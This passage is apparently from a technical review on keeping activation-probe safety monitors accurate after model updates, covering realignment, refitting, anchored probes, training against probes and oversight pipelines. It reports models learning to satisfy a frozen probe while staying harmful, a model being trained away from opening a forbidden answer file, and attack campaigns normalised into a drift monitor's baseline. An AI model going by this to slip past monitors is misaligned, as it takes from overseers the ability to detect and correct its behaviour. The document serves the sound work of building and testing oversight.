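Shire and Kim applied realignment to their nine first-phase cells, nine second-phase updates and nine LoRA runs. They fitted the maps on stored benign prompts, kept the old probes and thresholds, and checked whether the false-positive rate came within a factor of 1.5 of its target. The rate fell outside this range in all 27 cases with ridge maps and in 13 with orthogonal maps. Those 13 were six first-phase cells, four second-phase updates and three LoRA runs.

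This is consistent with Duan's result because the two studies measured different things. Duan's rule uses only AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A realigned probe could rank every prompt exactly as before but give scores that are all 10% closer to 0. In the bell-curve example, the share of benign prompts scoring above the 2.33 threshold would then fall from 1% to about 0.5%, and the share of harmful prompts above it would fall from 75% to 66%. The AUROC would be unchanged, so Duan's rule would count this as a complete recovery.

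The rule also explains why no cell in Duan's study needed score calibration. Calibration usually rescales scores without changing their order, which leaves AUROC unchanged, so a rule based on AUROC can't show that calibration is needed.

The probes also started in different conditions. Duan repaired probes whose ranking had deteriorated. None of Shire and Kim's frozen probes were stale by Duan's criteria, so realignment had hardly any lost ranking to restore.

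It is less clear why ridge maps miss the target so consistently. The penalty tends to make a ridge map predict activations closer to average than the real ones, which would shrink the scores as in the example. Shire and Kim tested this explanation in an earlier run. As they expected, orthogonal maps came closer to the target than ridge maps in most cases, but a prediction about the spread of the scores was wrong.

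If the monitor still ranks labelled prompts as well as it did before the update, the overseer only needs to set a new threshold. If the ranking has become worse, the overseer can realign the activations and then set a new threshold using the resulting scores. The overseer should set this threshold on different prompts from those used to fit the realignment map, because a map matches activations better on the prompts it was fitted to than on new ones.

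One advantage of realignment over the other label-free repairs is that it is hard to poison. Shire and Kim added the same kind of high-scoring harmful prompts to the data for the maps, making up at most 1% of it. The false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cells.

### Refitting on labelled data

Refitting means training a new probe on the updated model's activations. This takes little work for a probe on prompts, because the stored labels are still correct, but for a probe on responses somebody has to label new text.

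Refitting a probe may make the monitor better than it was before the update, because the new probe can use information that the old one couldn't. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* trained new truth probes on checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, each with a million labels. The error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. The gain may be small on finished models. When Shire and Kim refit their probes after eight public updates and six LoRA runs, the median change in AUROC was only 0.002.

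Adding a few labels to realignment may not help. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, probes transferred without labels often matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labels, and adapting the transferred probes with 25 labels usually didn't improve them. A refit probe always needs a new threshold, because it has its own scale of scores. No repair in the table can recover information that the update removed. Laubrock's probes at the answer position did somewhat worse after post-training in four of six model families, for at least one kind of text, even when they were trained on the updated model. If a refit isn't good enough, the overseer has to read a different layer or position, or change the model itself.

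Refitting a dictionary of features takes much more compute than refitting a probe, but realignment can provide a starting point. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between small and large models of the same family. To use the small model's dictionary on the large one, they converted each of the large model's activations to the small model's form, applied the dictionary, and converted the result back. Both maps can be merged into the dictionary's weights so that it works directly on the large model's activations.

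The transferred dictionary was worse than one trained on the large model. But when it was used as a starting point for further training, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computing, including the computing needed for the maps. Two versions of one model have activation vectors of the same length, so the transfer might work better after an ordinary update, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. The overseer would still need to check the feature labels.

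### Moving stored averages into the new model

Sometimes the overseer no longer has the old prompts. A company may have had to delete users' harmful requests for privacy reasons, but kept their average activation. It can still build a simple monitor that flags a prompt if its activation is closer to the harmful average than to the benign one. After an update, both averages are out of date, and the company can't recompute the harmful one.

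Research on continual learning deals with nearly the same problem. In class-incremental learning, a network learns to recognize a few classes of images, then a few more, and so on, without keeping the earlier images. It stores the average activation of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Each round of training changes the activations, so the stored averages no longer match them.

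Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, estimate how far an old average has moved from the movement of the current training images. Let $h_i$ and $h'_i$ be the activations of current example $i$ before and after the update, and $\mu$ the stored average of an old class. The corrected average is

$$\hat{\mu}' = \mu + \frac{\sum_i v_i\,(h'_i - h_i)}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - \mu \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

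The weight $v_i$ is largest for examples that were close to the old average, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Suppose $\mu$ is (2, 0), $\sigma$ is 1, and the company has three current prompts:

| Prompt | Distance from $\mu$ before the update | Weight | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.607 | (1, 0) |
| B | 2 | 0.135 | (2, 1) |
| C | 6 | almost 0 | (−3, 0) |

The weighted average movement is (1.18, 0.18), so the corrected average is (3.18, 0.18). The unweighted average movement would have been (0, 0.33), because the movement of the distant prompt C would have cancelled the others in the first coordinate.

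In a test on 200 kinds of birds, split across six rounds of training, this correction raised the final accuracy from 37.4% to 49.3%. When training also limited changes to important weights, the gain was smaller, from 54.2% to 56.4%.

The method assumes that everything near an old average moves by about the same amount. If an update doubles all activations, an average at 2 should move to 4. But a current example at 3 moves by 3, so the method would put the average at 5. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) avoids this error by fitting a map from old activations to new ones on the current data, then passing each stored average through it. In the example, the map would double its input and put the average at 4. This is realignment in the opposite direction, since it brings the old averages to the new model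 instead of new activations back to the old probe.

The table shows accuracy over all classes after ten rounds of training. The network for cars started from a pretrained model, and the others learned from scratch.

| Images | No correction | Yu and colleagues' method | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.5% | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet100 | 44.0% | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 53.4% | 53.3% | 62.9% |

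The older method hardly helped here, probably because the activations moved much further than in its original tests. The learned map did better, but recomputing the averages from the old images would have been more accurate. The map is trained only on current data, so it can be inaccurate for old classes that resemble nothing in that data. For a monitor, ordinary traffic may therefore be a poor guide to how the activations of rare, dangerous requests have moved.

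Other methods correct for drift differently. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024) gives more weight to current examples that the classifier treats like the old class, even if they are further from it. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also corrects the spread of each class, which matters because a monitor's false-positive rate depends on the spread of benign scores. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) estimates the drift from the inputs that arrive after training, much as an overseer might use live traffic.

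### Keeping old hazards in the training data

A refit can itself cause forgetting. Suppose a probe reads two activations, one that rises for cyberattacks and one that rises for poisons. A benign prompt has activations (0, 0), a cyberattack request has (3, 0) and a poison request has (0, 3). The original probe adds the two activations and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 1.5, so it catches both kinds of request.

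After an update, the overseer refits the probe on the last month's labelled prompts, which include many cyberattack requests but none about poisons. The second activation is 0 on all of these prompts, so the new probe gives it no weight and reads only the first. The probe then scores a poison request 0, even though its AUROC is 1 on a test set from the same month.

The usual remedy in continual learning is replay, also called rehearsal, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. For a monitor, the overseer keeps labelled prompts for every hazard, runs them through the updated model, and adds the resulting activations to the recent data before refitting. They should store the prompts rather than only the activations, since stored activations come from the old model. They also need to weight the examples so that recent cases don't outweigh older ones. If the data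 contains 20,000 cyberattack requests and 200 stored poison requests, giving each poison request a weight of 100 makes the two hazards count equally. To check the refitted monitor, the overseer should measure detection separately for each hazard on prompts they kept out of the refit.

No published study seems to have tested replay for safety probes, but there is some evidence from image classifiers. Gomez-Villa and colleagues ran NNCSL, an existing method that relies on replay, on CIFAR-100 with labels for a quarter of the images. It reached 35.3% accuracy with 500 stored images and 9.3% with none. They caution that removing the stored images from a method designed around them isn't a fair comparison, so these figures overstate the benefit of replay in general. In another test, recomputing each class average from 20 stored images was about as accurate as their learned map on two datasets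 and slightly more accurate on a third.

Replay should be easier for a probe than for these image classifiers, which have to replay old examples while the whole network trains. A probe's overseer only has to run the stored prompts through the finished model once. Storing 50 prompts for each of 20 hazards would give 1,000 in total, as many as Shire and Kim used to reset a threshold.

If the overseer can't keep the prompts, they can store labelled activations instead and map them into the new model before refitting the monitor. Gomez-Villa and colleagues describe an earlier image-classification method that does this. Storing activations keeps more information about each hazard than storing a single average, but takes more space. Stored activations may still violate a privacy rule, because tools such as natural-language autoencoders can recover at least the gist of a text from its activations.

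## Building probes and models that stay matched

Realignment and refitting repair a monitor after an update has damaged it. An engineer can also try to prevent the damage, either by building a probe that depends less on how the model arranges its activations or by changing the training so that model and probe stay matched.

### Probes that read angles to fixed examples

Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, take the first approach. They describe each prompt by its angles to a few hundred stored examples, called anchors. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector for a prompt $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the probe's inputs are the $k$ numbers

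$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x) \cdot h(a_j)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert h(a_j) \rVert}\right).$$

The engineer then trains an ordinary probe on these angles with the usual labels. On an unchanged model, these anchored probes perform only slightly worse than standard probes. In two tests of recognising unsafe answers, anchored probes had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for standard probes.

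Angles stay the same when an update rotates all the activations together or multiplies them by one number, provided the overseer also runs the anchors through the updated model. In the earlier two-activation example, the short harmful prompt at (3, 1) makes an angle of 26.6° with a benign anchor at (1, 1). The angle is still 26.6° after the 30° rotation, but it falls to 3.4° if the overseer keeps the anchor's old activation. A shift changes the angle even with a recomputed anchor activation. For example, adding 2 to $h_1$ for both prompts reduces the angle from 26.6° to 7.1°.

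The local version of the method measures angles at one layer. The global version joins the activation vectors from all layers end to end and measures angles between these long vectors. It still produces one number per anchor, so the same probe fits models with different widths and depths.

To test for staleness, Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's set-up. They trained probes on XSTest, froze them, and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The global version joined the six layers that Duan had monitored, and the results for the other two kinds of probe are averaged over those layers. All the anchors kept their old activations. The table shows the average change in AUROC.

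| Model | Update | Examples | Standard | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | 256 | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | 512 | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 256 | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 512 | −0.080 | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 256 | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 512 | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.075 |
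| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 256 | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 512 | −0.051 | −0.004 | −0.065 |

The global probes lost the least in every row. On the larger model, though, the local probes did worse than standard ones after all four updates. The local probes also use angles, so angles alone can't explain why the global probes did better. Joining six layers into one long vector may matter more, because an update that disturbs one layer changes only part of that vector. A standard probe that read all six layers at once would help settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

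Running the anchors through the updated model should cancel a rotation, and it cut the worst local loss from 0.130 to 0.067. But it raised the smaller model's global loss after LoRA on 512 examples from 0.036 to 0.065. Using the cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself nearly doubled the smaller model's global losses, although the cosine and the angle carry the same information.

This test measured only AUROC, so an overseer who uses anchored probes still has to check the alarm threshold after each update.

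The same probes can sometimes work on a different model. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict the right answers to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Another probe, which predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem, fell to 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, even though that model contained the information needed, since a probe trained on it directly reached 0.787. The anchors need no labels, but the overseer needs some labelled examples from the new model to tell whether the transfer worked.

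### Training the model to keep content readable

No choice of inputs can help a probe if the update removes the information. Dingeto addresses this with RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which changes the training of the model itself. The developer chooses some content that should stay readable and attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one of the model's layers. The heads and the model then train together on the joint loss

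$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta), y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the heads' weights. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second is the heads' error in predicting the chosen content $y$ from the activations $h$, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. Because the second term also depends on $\theta$, training pushes the model to store the content in a form that a linear predictor can read.

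In the main experiment, Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M. The heads had to predict which of 8, 64 or 512 chosen words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which of those words was eight tokens back.

Low error in the heads isn't good evidence that the content is readable. If a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that always answers "absent" is right 99% of the time. This happened with 512 words, where the heads minimized their loss but a new probe could read nothing. Dingeto fixed this by weighting the examples so that "present" and "absent" counted equally, and measured all the results with new probes that weren't used in training.

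| Chosen words | Equal weighting | $w$ | Extra loss on text (nats) | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | No | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | No | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase in loss of 0.010 nats raises the model's perplexity by about 1%, and Dingeto could not distinguish that increase from zero with three runs. With 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%, which few developers would accept. The model's activation vector has only 768 numbers, so 512 words may take up too much of it. Perplexity might rise less in a wider model, but Dingeto tested no model larger than 160 million parameters.

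The benefit also disappears if later training leaves out the heads. Dingeto fine-tuned the 64-word model on ordinary text without them and trained new probes during the process. The probes' accuracy at naming the word eight tokens back fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps, and their AUROC for the presence of words was almost back to the ordinary level by step 2,000. Including the heads' loss in every tenth step kept the accuracy at 89%. So a customer who fine-tunes a RECAP model without the heads could remove the benefit in a few minutes of training.

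An overseer would have to decide early what to protect, because RECAP did not help a monitor on words that the heads had never covered. The protected content was also much simpler than "this request is harmful". Software can automatically label the presence of a word in any amount of text, but a head for harmful requests would need labelled prompts throughout training. And readable content need not affect what the model does. When Dingeto replaced the activations that the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed.

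### Keeping the old classifier in the training loss

RECAP lets its heads change along with the model, so the content stays readable, but this doesn't keep an older probe valid. A method from image search uses a fixed classifier instead. A face-search system stores an embedding vector for every photo in its gallery and compares each new photo's embedding with the stored ones. When the company running the system replaces the model, the new embeddings no longer match the old ones, so it has to process the whole gallery again.

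Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, avoid this by making the new model work with the old model's classifier. If $w_\phi$ are the weights that produce the new embeddings, $w_c$ the new classifier's weights and $w_c^{\text{old}}$ those of the old classifier, which stay fixed, training minimizes

$$L(w_c, w_\phi) + \lambda\, L(w_c^{\text{old}}, w_\phi).$$

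The second term is the old classifier's error on the new embeddings. In the experiments, the old model trained on half the people in a set of celebrity photos and the new one on all of them. The table shows how often each system identified a face correctly, at a threshold where 1% of searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match.

| Model for new photos | Model for the gallery | Correct |
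|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained separately | Old | 0.0% |
| New, with a penalty on distance from the old embeddings | Old | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 67.2% |
| New, backward-compatible | Same new model | 73.9% |
| New, trained separately | Same new model | 76.9% |

The third row suggests that penalizing movement of the activations may not protect a probe. The penalty pulled each embedding towards its old position but didn't preserve what the system used the embeddings for. The old classifier's error measures that more directly. The last two rows show that compatibility lowered the new model's accuracy by about three percentage points. Compatibility failed when the researchers switched from a standard loss to a very different one, and when they made all the new embeddings non-negative.

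Repeated updates are harder. Shen and colleagues trained a third model to be compatible with the second, which was itself compatible with the first. With the first model's gallery, the third model identified 36.1% of faces, better than the first model's own 22.6% but worse than the second model's 39.0%. *Privacy-Preserving Model Upgrades with Bidirectional Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) attributes this kind of limit to the trade-offs of keeping later models compatible with the oldest gallery. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, prepare for the update by storing extra information about each image when the old model processes it. They later use this information to convert the old embeddings into new ones. The new model trains without any constraint, and retrieval accuracy on ImageNet was 18.1% higher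 than with backward-compatible training.

A developer could apply Shen and colleagues' idea to a safety probe by adding the frozen probe's error on labelled prompts to the fine-tuning loss. Training would then push the probe's scores above the threshold for harmful prompts and below it for benign ones. There seems to be no published test of this. Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, which should make compatibility easier than it was for face models trained separately. But the overseer would need a separate labelled set to test the probe, because the model would have been trained to produce the right scores on the prompts in the loss.

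### Refitting the probe at every step

Some researchers put a probe in the training loss for a different purpose, to change how the model behaves. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models to be less harmful or more honest, with probe scores as the only signal of what counts as harmful or dishonest. At each step the model writes answers, and the probe gives every token a score $z$, where a positive score means harmful. The loss is

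$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the answers. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and one below −1 adds nothing. The second term, the KL anchor, penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary, harmless exchanges. Without it, the model could lower its scores by changing how it answers everything.

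The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- Frozen: the probe stays as it was at the start.
- Continuously updated: after each change to the model, the probe continues training from its current weights, on the same 750 harmful and 750 benign labelled answers passed through the new model.
- Retrained: after each change, a new probe trains from scratch on those answers.

They tested this on Mistral 7B Instruct and on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits other evidence that models can learn to satisfy a fixed monitor without giving up the behaviour. Continuously updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, and retrained ones worked about as well. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, one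 continuously updated linear probe raised the honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and 16 raised it to 0.75.

During the harmfulness training, the directions of the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° from where they started. Refitting may have caused some of this rotation, since several directions can separate the same two classes. But the rotation shows how far a probe may have to move within 50 training steps.

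After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the finished models and took the best layer of each. The probes read the property almost as well as before:

| Model and property | AUROC before training | After training against one linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 |

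Updating the probe improved the behaviour but wasn't needed to keep harmfulness readable, since harmfulness was just as readable in the models trained against frozen probes.

The probe loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, so the models trained against harmfulness almost never refused openly. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled text. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

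### The dispute over training against monitors

An overseer trusts a probe partly because nothing in training has pushed the model to change the probe's score. Once the score is part of the loss, a low reading can mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the probe no longer detects it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure may stop being reliable when it becomes a target. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

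Libon and colleagues reply that their results don't support a blanket ban, because in their experiments the behaviour improved and new probes could still detect the property. They agree with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that both the benefits and the risks need more research.

Their reply concerns new probes, but an overseer may also want to know whether the old one still works. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of monitoring, based on whether the overseer can reuse the original probe or needs to refit a linear probe, fit a nonlinear one, read another layer, or have a different model read the text. They repeated the harmfulness training and compared it with a version that uses the score only as a reward.

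When gradients pass through the probe, training can lower a text's score by changing the activations that the text produces. When the score is only a reward, training instead makes low-scoring texts more likely, and it has no direct way to change the score of a text that the model has already written. In the table, the reward comes from a frozen copy of the original model.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of original probe |
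|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | Score as a reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradients through the probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | Score as a reward | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

Training with gradients made the original probe almost useless on Llama, while training with the reward left it nearly intact and reduced harmfulness further. However, the models trained with the reward answered fewer safe prompts that sound harmful. Each setting was run only once, and the methods also used different kinds of probe.

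A second experiment by Fel and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. They trained a model on number puzzles and used a probe to discourage it from opening a forbidden file that contained the answer. After 150 updates, the original probe's accuracy had fallen from 98% to 57% with gradients, but only to 87–90% without them. A refitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every case.

Wehner and Fritz found a similar pattern in a small model, Gemma-3-1B, that they trained to be less toxic. In one method, a probe's only role was to choose which of five candidate answers the model should prefer. After training, that probe still had an AUROC of 0.977, and newly trained probes reached 0.926. When a text classifier chose the answers instead, new probes reached only 0.770. So leaving probes out of the training didn't guarantee that toxicity would stay easy for probes to detect. They ran each method once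 and describe the results as noisy.

These studies suggest that passing gradients through a probe can quickly make it inaccurate, and that refitting the probe usually restores its accuracy. But refitting doesn't always work. In Fel and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, some of the most effective penalties at the last layer left nothing that even a nonlinear probe could read.

It is less clear whether the refitted probes would catch bad behaviour by the trained models themselves. Many of the tests used labelled text that the trained model hadn't written, such as harmful answers from a public dataset or the original model's attempts at the puzzles. These tests show that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and benign text when reading such examples. A model that had learned a new way to deceive might not represent its own deception in the same way,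 and the overseer would have no labelled examples of that deception for refitting the probes.

Libon and colleagues also trained their models briefly, for 50 steps on harmfulness and 30 on honesty, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. They did not establish whether the property would stay readable under stronger optimization.

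## Running the checks in an oversight pipeline

An overseer needs a routine for testing and repairing the monitor whenever the model changes, and a rule for when to stop relying on the monitor. No published system seems to do all of this for a model that keeps learning, but an overseer can assemble one from methods that researchers have tested separately.

### From an update to a decision

Suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot, which has a probe for cyberattack requests. The routine could run like this:

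1. Keep a record for every monitor. It identifies the checkpoint behind the monitor by a hash of the weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes). It also lists the chat template, the layer and token position, the threshold, and the prompts that set the threshold.
2. Before each release, compare the new model's hash and template with the record. If either differs, hold the release until the checks finish.
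3. Run the reference set through the new model, first with the old template and then with the new one.
4. At the old threshold, count the false alarms and the harmful prompts caught, separately for each hazard.
5. If either count breaks a limit set in advance, try the cheapest repair that could work.
6. Test the repaired monitor on labelled prompts that played no part in the repair.
7. If it passes, update the record and release the model. If it fails, try a stronger repair or stop relying on the monitor.

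For example, the company might accept a false-positive rate of up to 1.5% and a drop in detection of up to 5 percentage points. The old probe flagged 20 of 2,000 benign prompts (1%) and caught 375 of 500 harmful ones (75%). On the new model it flags 96 (4.8%) and catches 455 (91%), so it fails because its false-positive rate is too high. The company sets a new threshold using half of the benign prompts and tests it on the other half. If the probe now flags 12 of those 1,000 prompts (1.2%) and catches 370 of the 500 harmful ones (74%), it passes.

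Duan recommends revalidating monitors by default after any fine-tuning. After quantization, Duan suggests a cheap spot check, because a few probes did lose accuracy.

If no repair works, the company can keep the old model in service or switch to a classifier that reads only text, which doesn't depend on the new model's activations. Such a classifier can be expensive. In one test by Kramár and colleagues, a language model alone cost about fifty times as much as the same model paired with a probe. If an unchecked update goes live before anyone notices, the overseer also needs to re-examine the traffic since the update.

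### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a loop that covers many of these steps. The loop is meant to keep a safety classifier's verdicts in line with its owner's written policy, which may differ from what the classifier learned in training. The classifier is a separate model that reads each prompt with its response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. A language model applied the policy to produce the reference labels, which matched human labels about 92% to 93% of the time.

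A wrong "safe" verdict misses something harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, so Sandoval and Topcu trained a separate linear probe for each verdict on the classifier's activations. Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict is correct, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability is below 50%. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the reversals caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. Using two probes instead of one improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons.

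The same probabilities drive the maintenance loop:

1. For each verdict, count the items whose probability of being correct is below 0.5, and those below 0.95. A separate sequential test for each verdict raises an alarm when either count runs persistently above its normal rate.
2. After an alarm, label 300 items from the current mix of traffic and use them to update the probes.
3. Test the updated probes on another 300 labelled items. Accept them if the share of unsafe items caught is at most 5 points lower than before the drift, and the share of safe items blocked is at most 5 points higher.
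4. If they fail, label 300 more items and try again, up to four attempts.
5. If they still fail, fine-tune the classifier itself and refit the probes.

To test detection, the researchers used the classifier Llama-Guard-3 and ten categories of harm they had left out of the probes' training. Each simulated campaign added one category to ordinary traffic and steadily raised that category's share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The loop raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten per category, at a median share of 11.5%. At that point about 7,300 items had arrived since the campaign began, roughly 420 of them from the campaign. The loop also gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic, within the 30% the researchers had allowed.

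A simpler monitor, which compared old and new distributions of the classifier's own scores, also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, at a median share of 13.4%, but had no false alarms. The probes' main advantage is that the overseer can repair them without changing the classifier.

In a separate test of the full loop, 79 of 100 drift episodes ended with an accepted repair within the label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median episode used 600 labels. The share of unsafe items caught rose in only 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points. In one episode that Sandoval and Topcu describe in detail, the acceptance limit was 76%. The old probes already caught a median of 79% of unsafe items in the 79 repaired episodes, so many of those probes might have passed the test without a repair.

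The test could also fail a good repair, because 300 items contain few unsafe ones. One test block had 47 unsafe items, so the standard error was about 6 points, more than the 5-point tolerance. The researchers tried the fine-tuning step once, on an episode in which thirteen audits had failed to produce an acceptable repair. On a larger set of 2,820 items, refitted probes passed without fine-tuning, catching 78% of unsafe items compared with 79% after fine-tuning. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 430 unsafe items, which an overseer could store in advance.

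Sandoval and Topcu also tested repeated repairs by running five chains of successive campaigns, the longest of which had four accepted repairs. After each repair, the loop treated the campaign's share of traffic as normal. By the end of the longest chain, 54% of the reference traffic was attack material, and a fifth campaign raised no alarm. The loop also used the repaired probes' results as the standard for the next repair, so four repairs could lower detection by 20 points without failing a test. An overseer should keep the original standard as well, and audit some traffic even when there is no alarm.

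### If the model changes instead of the traffic

In the drift episodes, the inputs changed while the classifier stayed frozen, so the 79 repairs are not evidence about staleness. Whether the loop would help after an update depends on which model the owner updates.

If the owner updates only the chatbot, the separate classifier works as before and only its inputs, the chatbot's responses, change. The loop could therefore run as designed, but the experiments didn't include responses from an updated chatbot.

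If the owner updates the classifier, the change in weights would have to trigger the checks even without an alarm, because the alarm depends on probes that the update may have damaged. A stale probe might give wrong verdicts a high probability of being correct, and the counts would stay low.

The overseer would then run stored pairs through the new classifier. Their policy labels would still be valid, but the classifier might give some a different verdict, so the software would have to work out again which verdicts are wrong and which probe handles each pair. After repairing the probes, the overseer would also need to remeasure the normal alarm counts. These steps would require new human labels only if the stored pairs no longer resembled live traffic.

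Sandoval and Topcu updated the classifier in their one fine-tuning test, but they refitted the probes immediately. Comparing the refitted probes with the old ones on the fine-tuned classifier would have measured staleness directly.

The same changes would apply to a probe on the chatbot's own activations. If that probe reads responses, though, somebody also has to label new ones.

### Spending a limited checking budget

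An overseer with dozens of monitors may not be able to check all of them thoroughly after every update. Duan built a predictor that estimates, before anyone tests the updated model, how much AUROC each frozen probe will lose. It uses three kinds of information:

- The setting: the model, the monitor, the kind of update and the layer.
- The probe's results on the old model, including its AUROC, its calibration error and the share of positive cases it caught at a fixed false-positive rate.
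- The geometry of the probe and its training data, such as the length of its weight vector, the distance between the two class averages and the spread within each class.

Duan compared several standard learning methods with lookup tables, which predict the average past loss for similar cases. To test how well each generalises, Duan left one group out of the training data at a time and predicted that group's losses. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

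| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved it in three, falling short only on an unseen model. The study had only two models, so in that test the predictor learned from one and ranked probes on the other. An overseer with a different model therefore can't assume that the predictor will beat a simple table of past results. The gain for an unseen monitor is also fragile, because Duan compared the best of 16 learned versions with the best of only eight tables.

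The practical test was to rank the cells by predicted risk and check only the riskiest. When 30% of the cells were checked, the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the lookup table or random choice did. Large drops made up about 30% of all cells, so a perfect ranking would have caught nearly all of them. Duan describes the predictor's role as triage, not certification. A low predicted risk is a reason to check a monitor later, but it doesn't show that the monitor still works.

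An overseer may get much of the benefit without a predictor. In a comparison of input sets, the setting alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it only to 0.703. An overseer could start with simple rules from the same benchmark, such as prioritizing checks after fine-tuning over those after quantization, and checking personal-data probes first.

For probes on prompts, it may be easier to check everything, because one run of the stored prompts gives the activations at every layer, and checking six probes takes hardly more compute than checking one. The budget matters more for monitors that need fresh human labels. For these, the overseer should consider the harm from a missed failure as well as its probability. A probe for bioweapon requests with a 10% risk of failure may deserve a check before a probe for rude language with a 60% risk. It also makes sense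 to spend part of the budget on randomly chosen monitors, since otherwise nobody would find out where the predicted risks are wrong.

### How often to check during reinforcement learning

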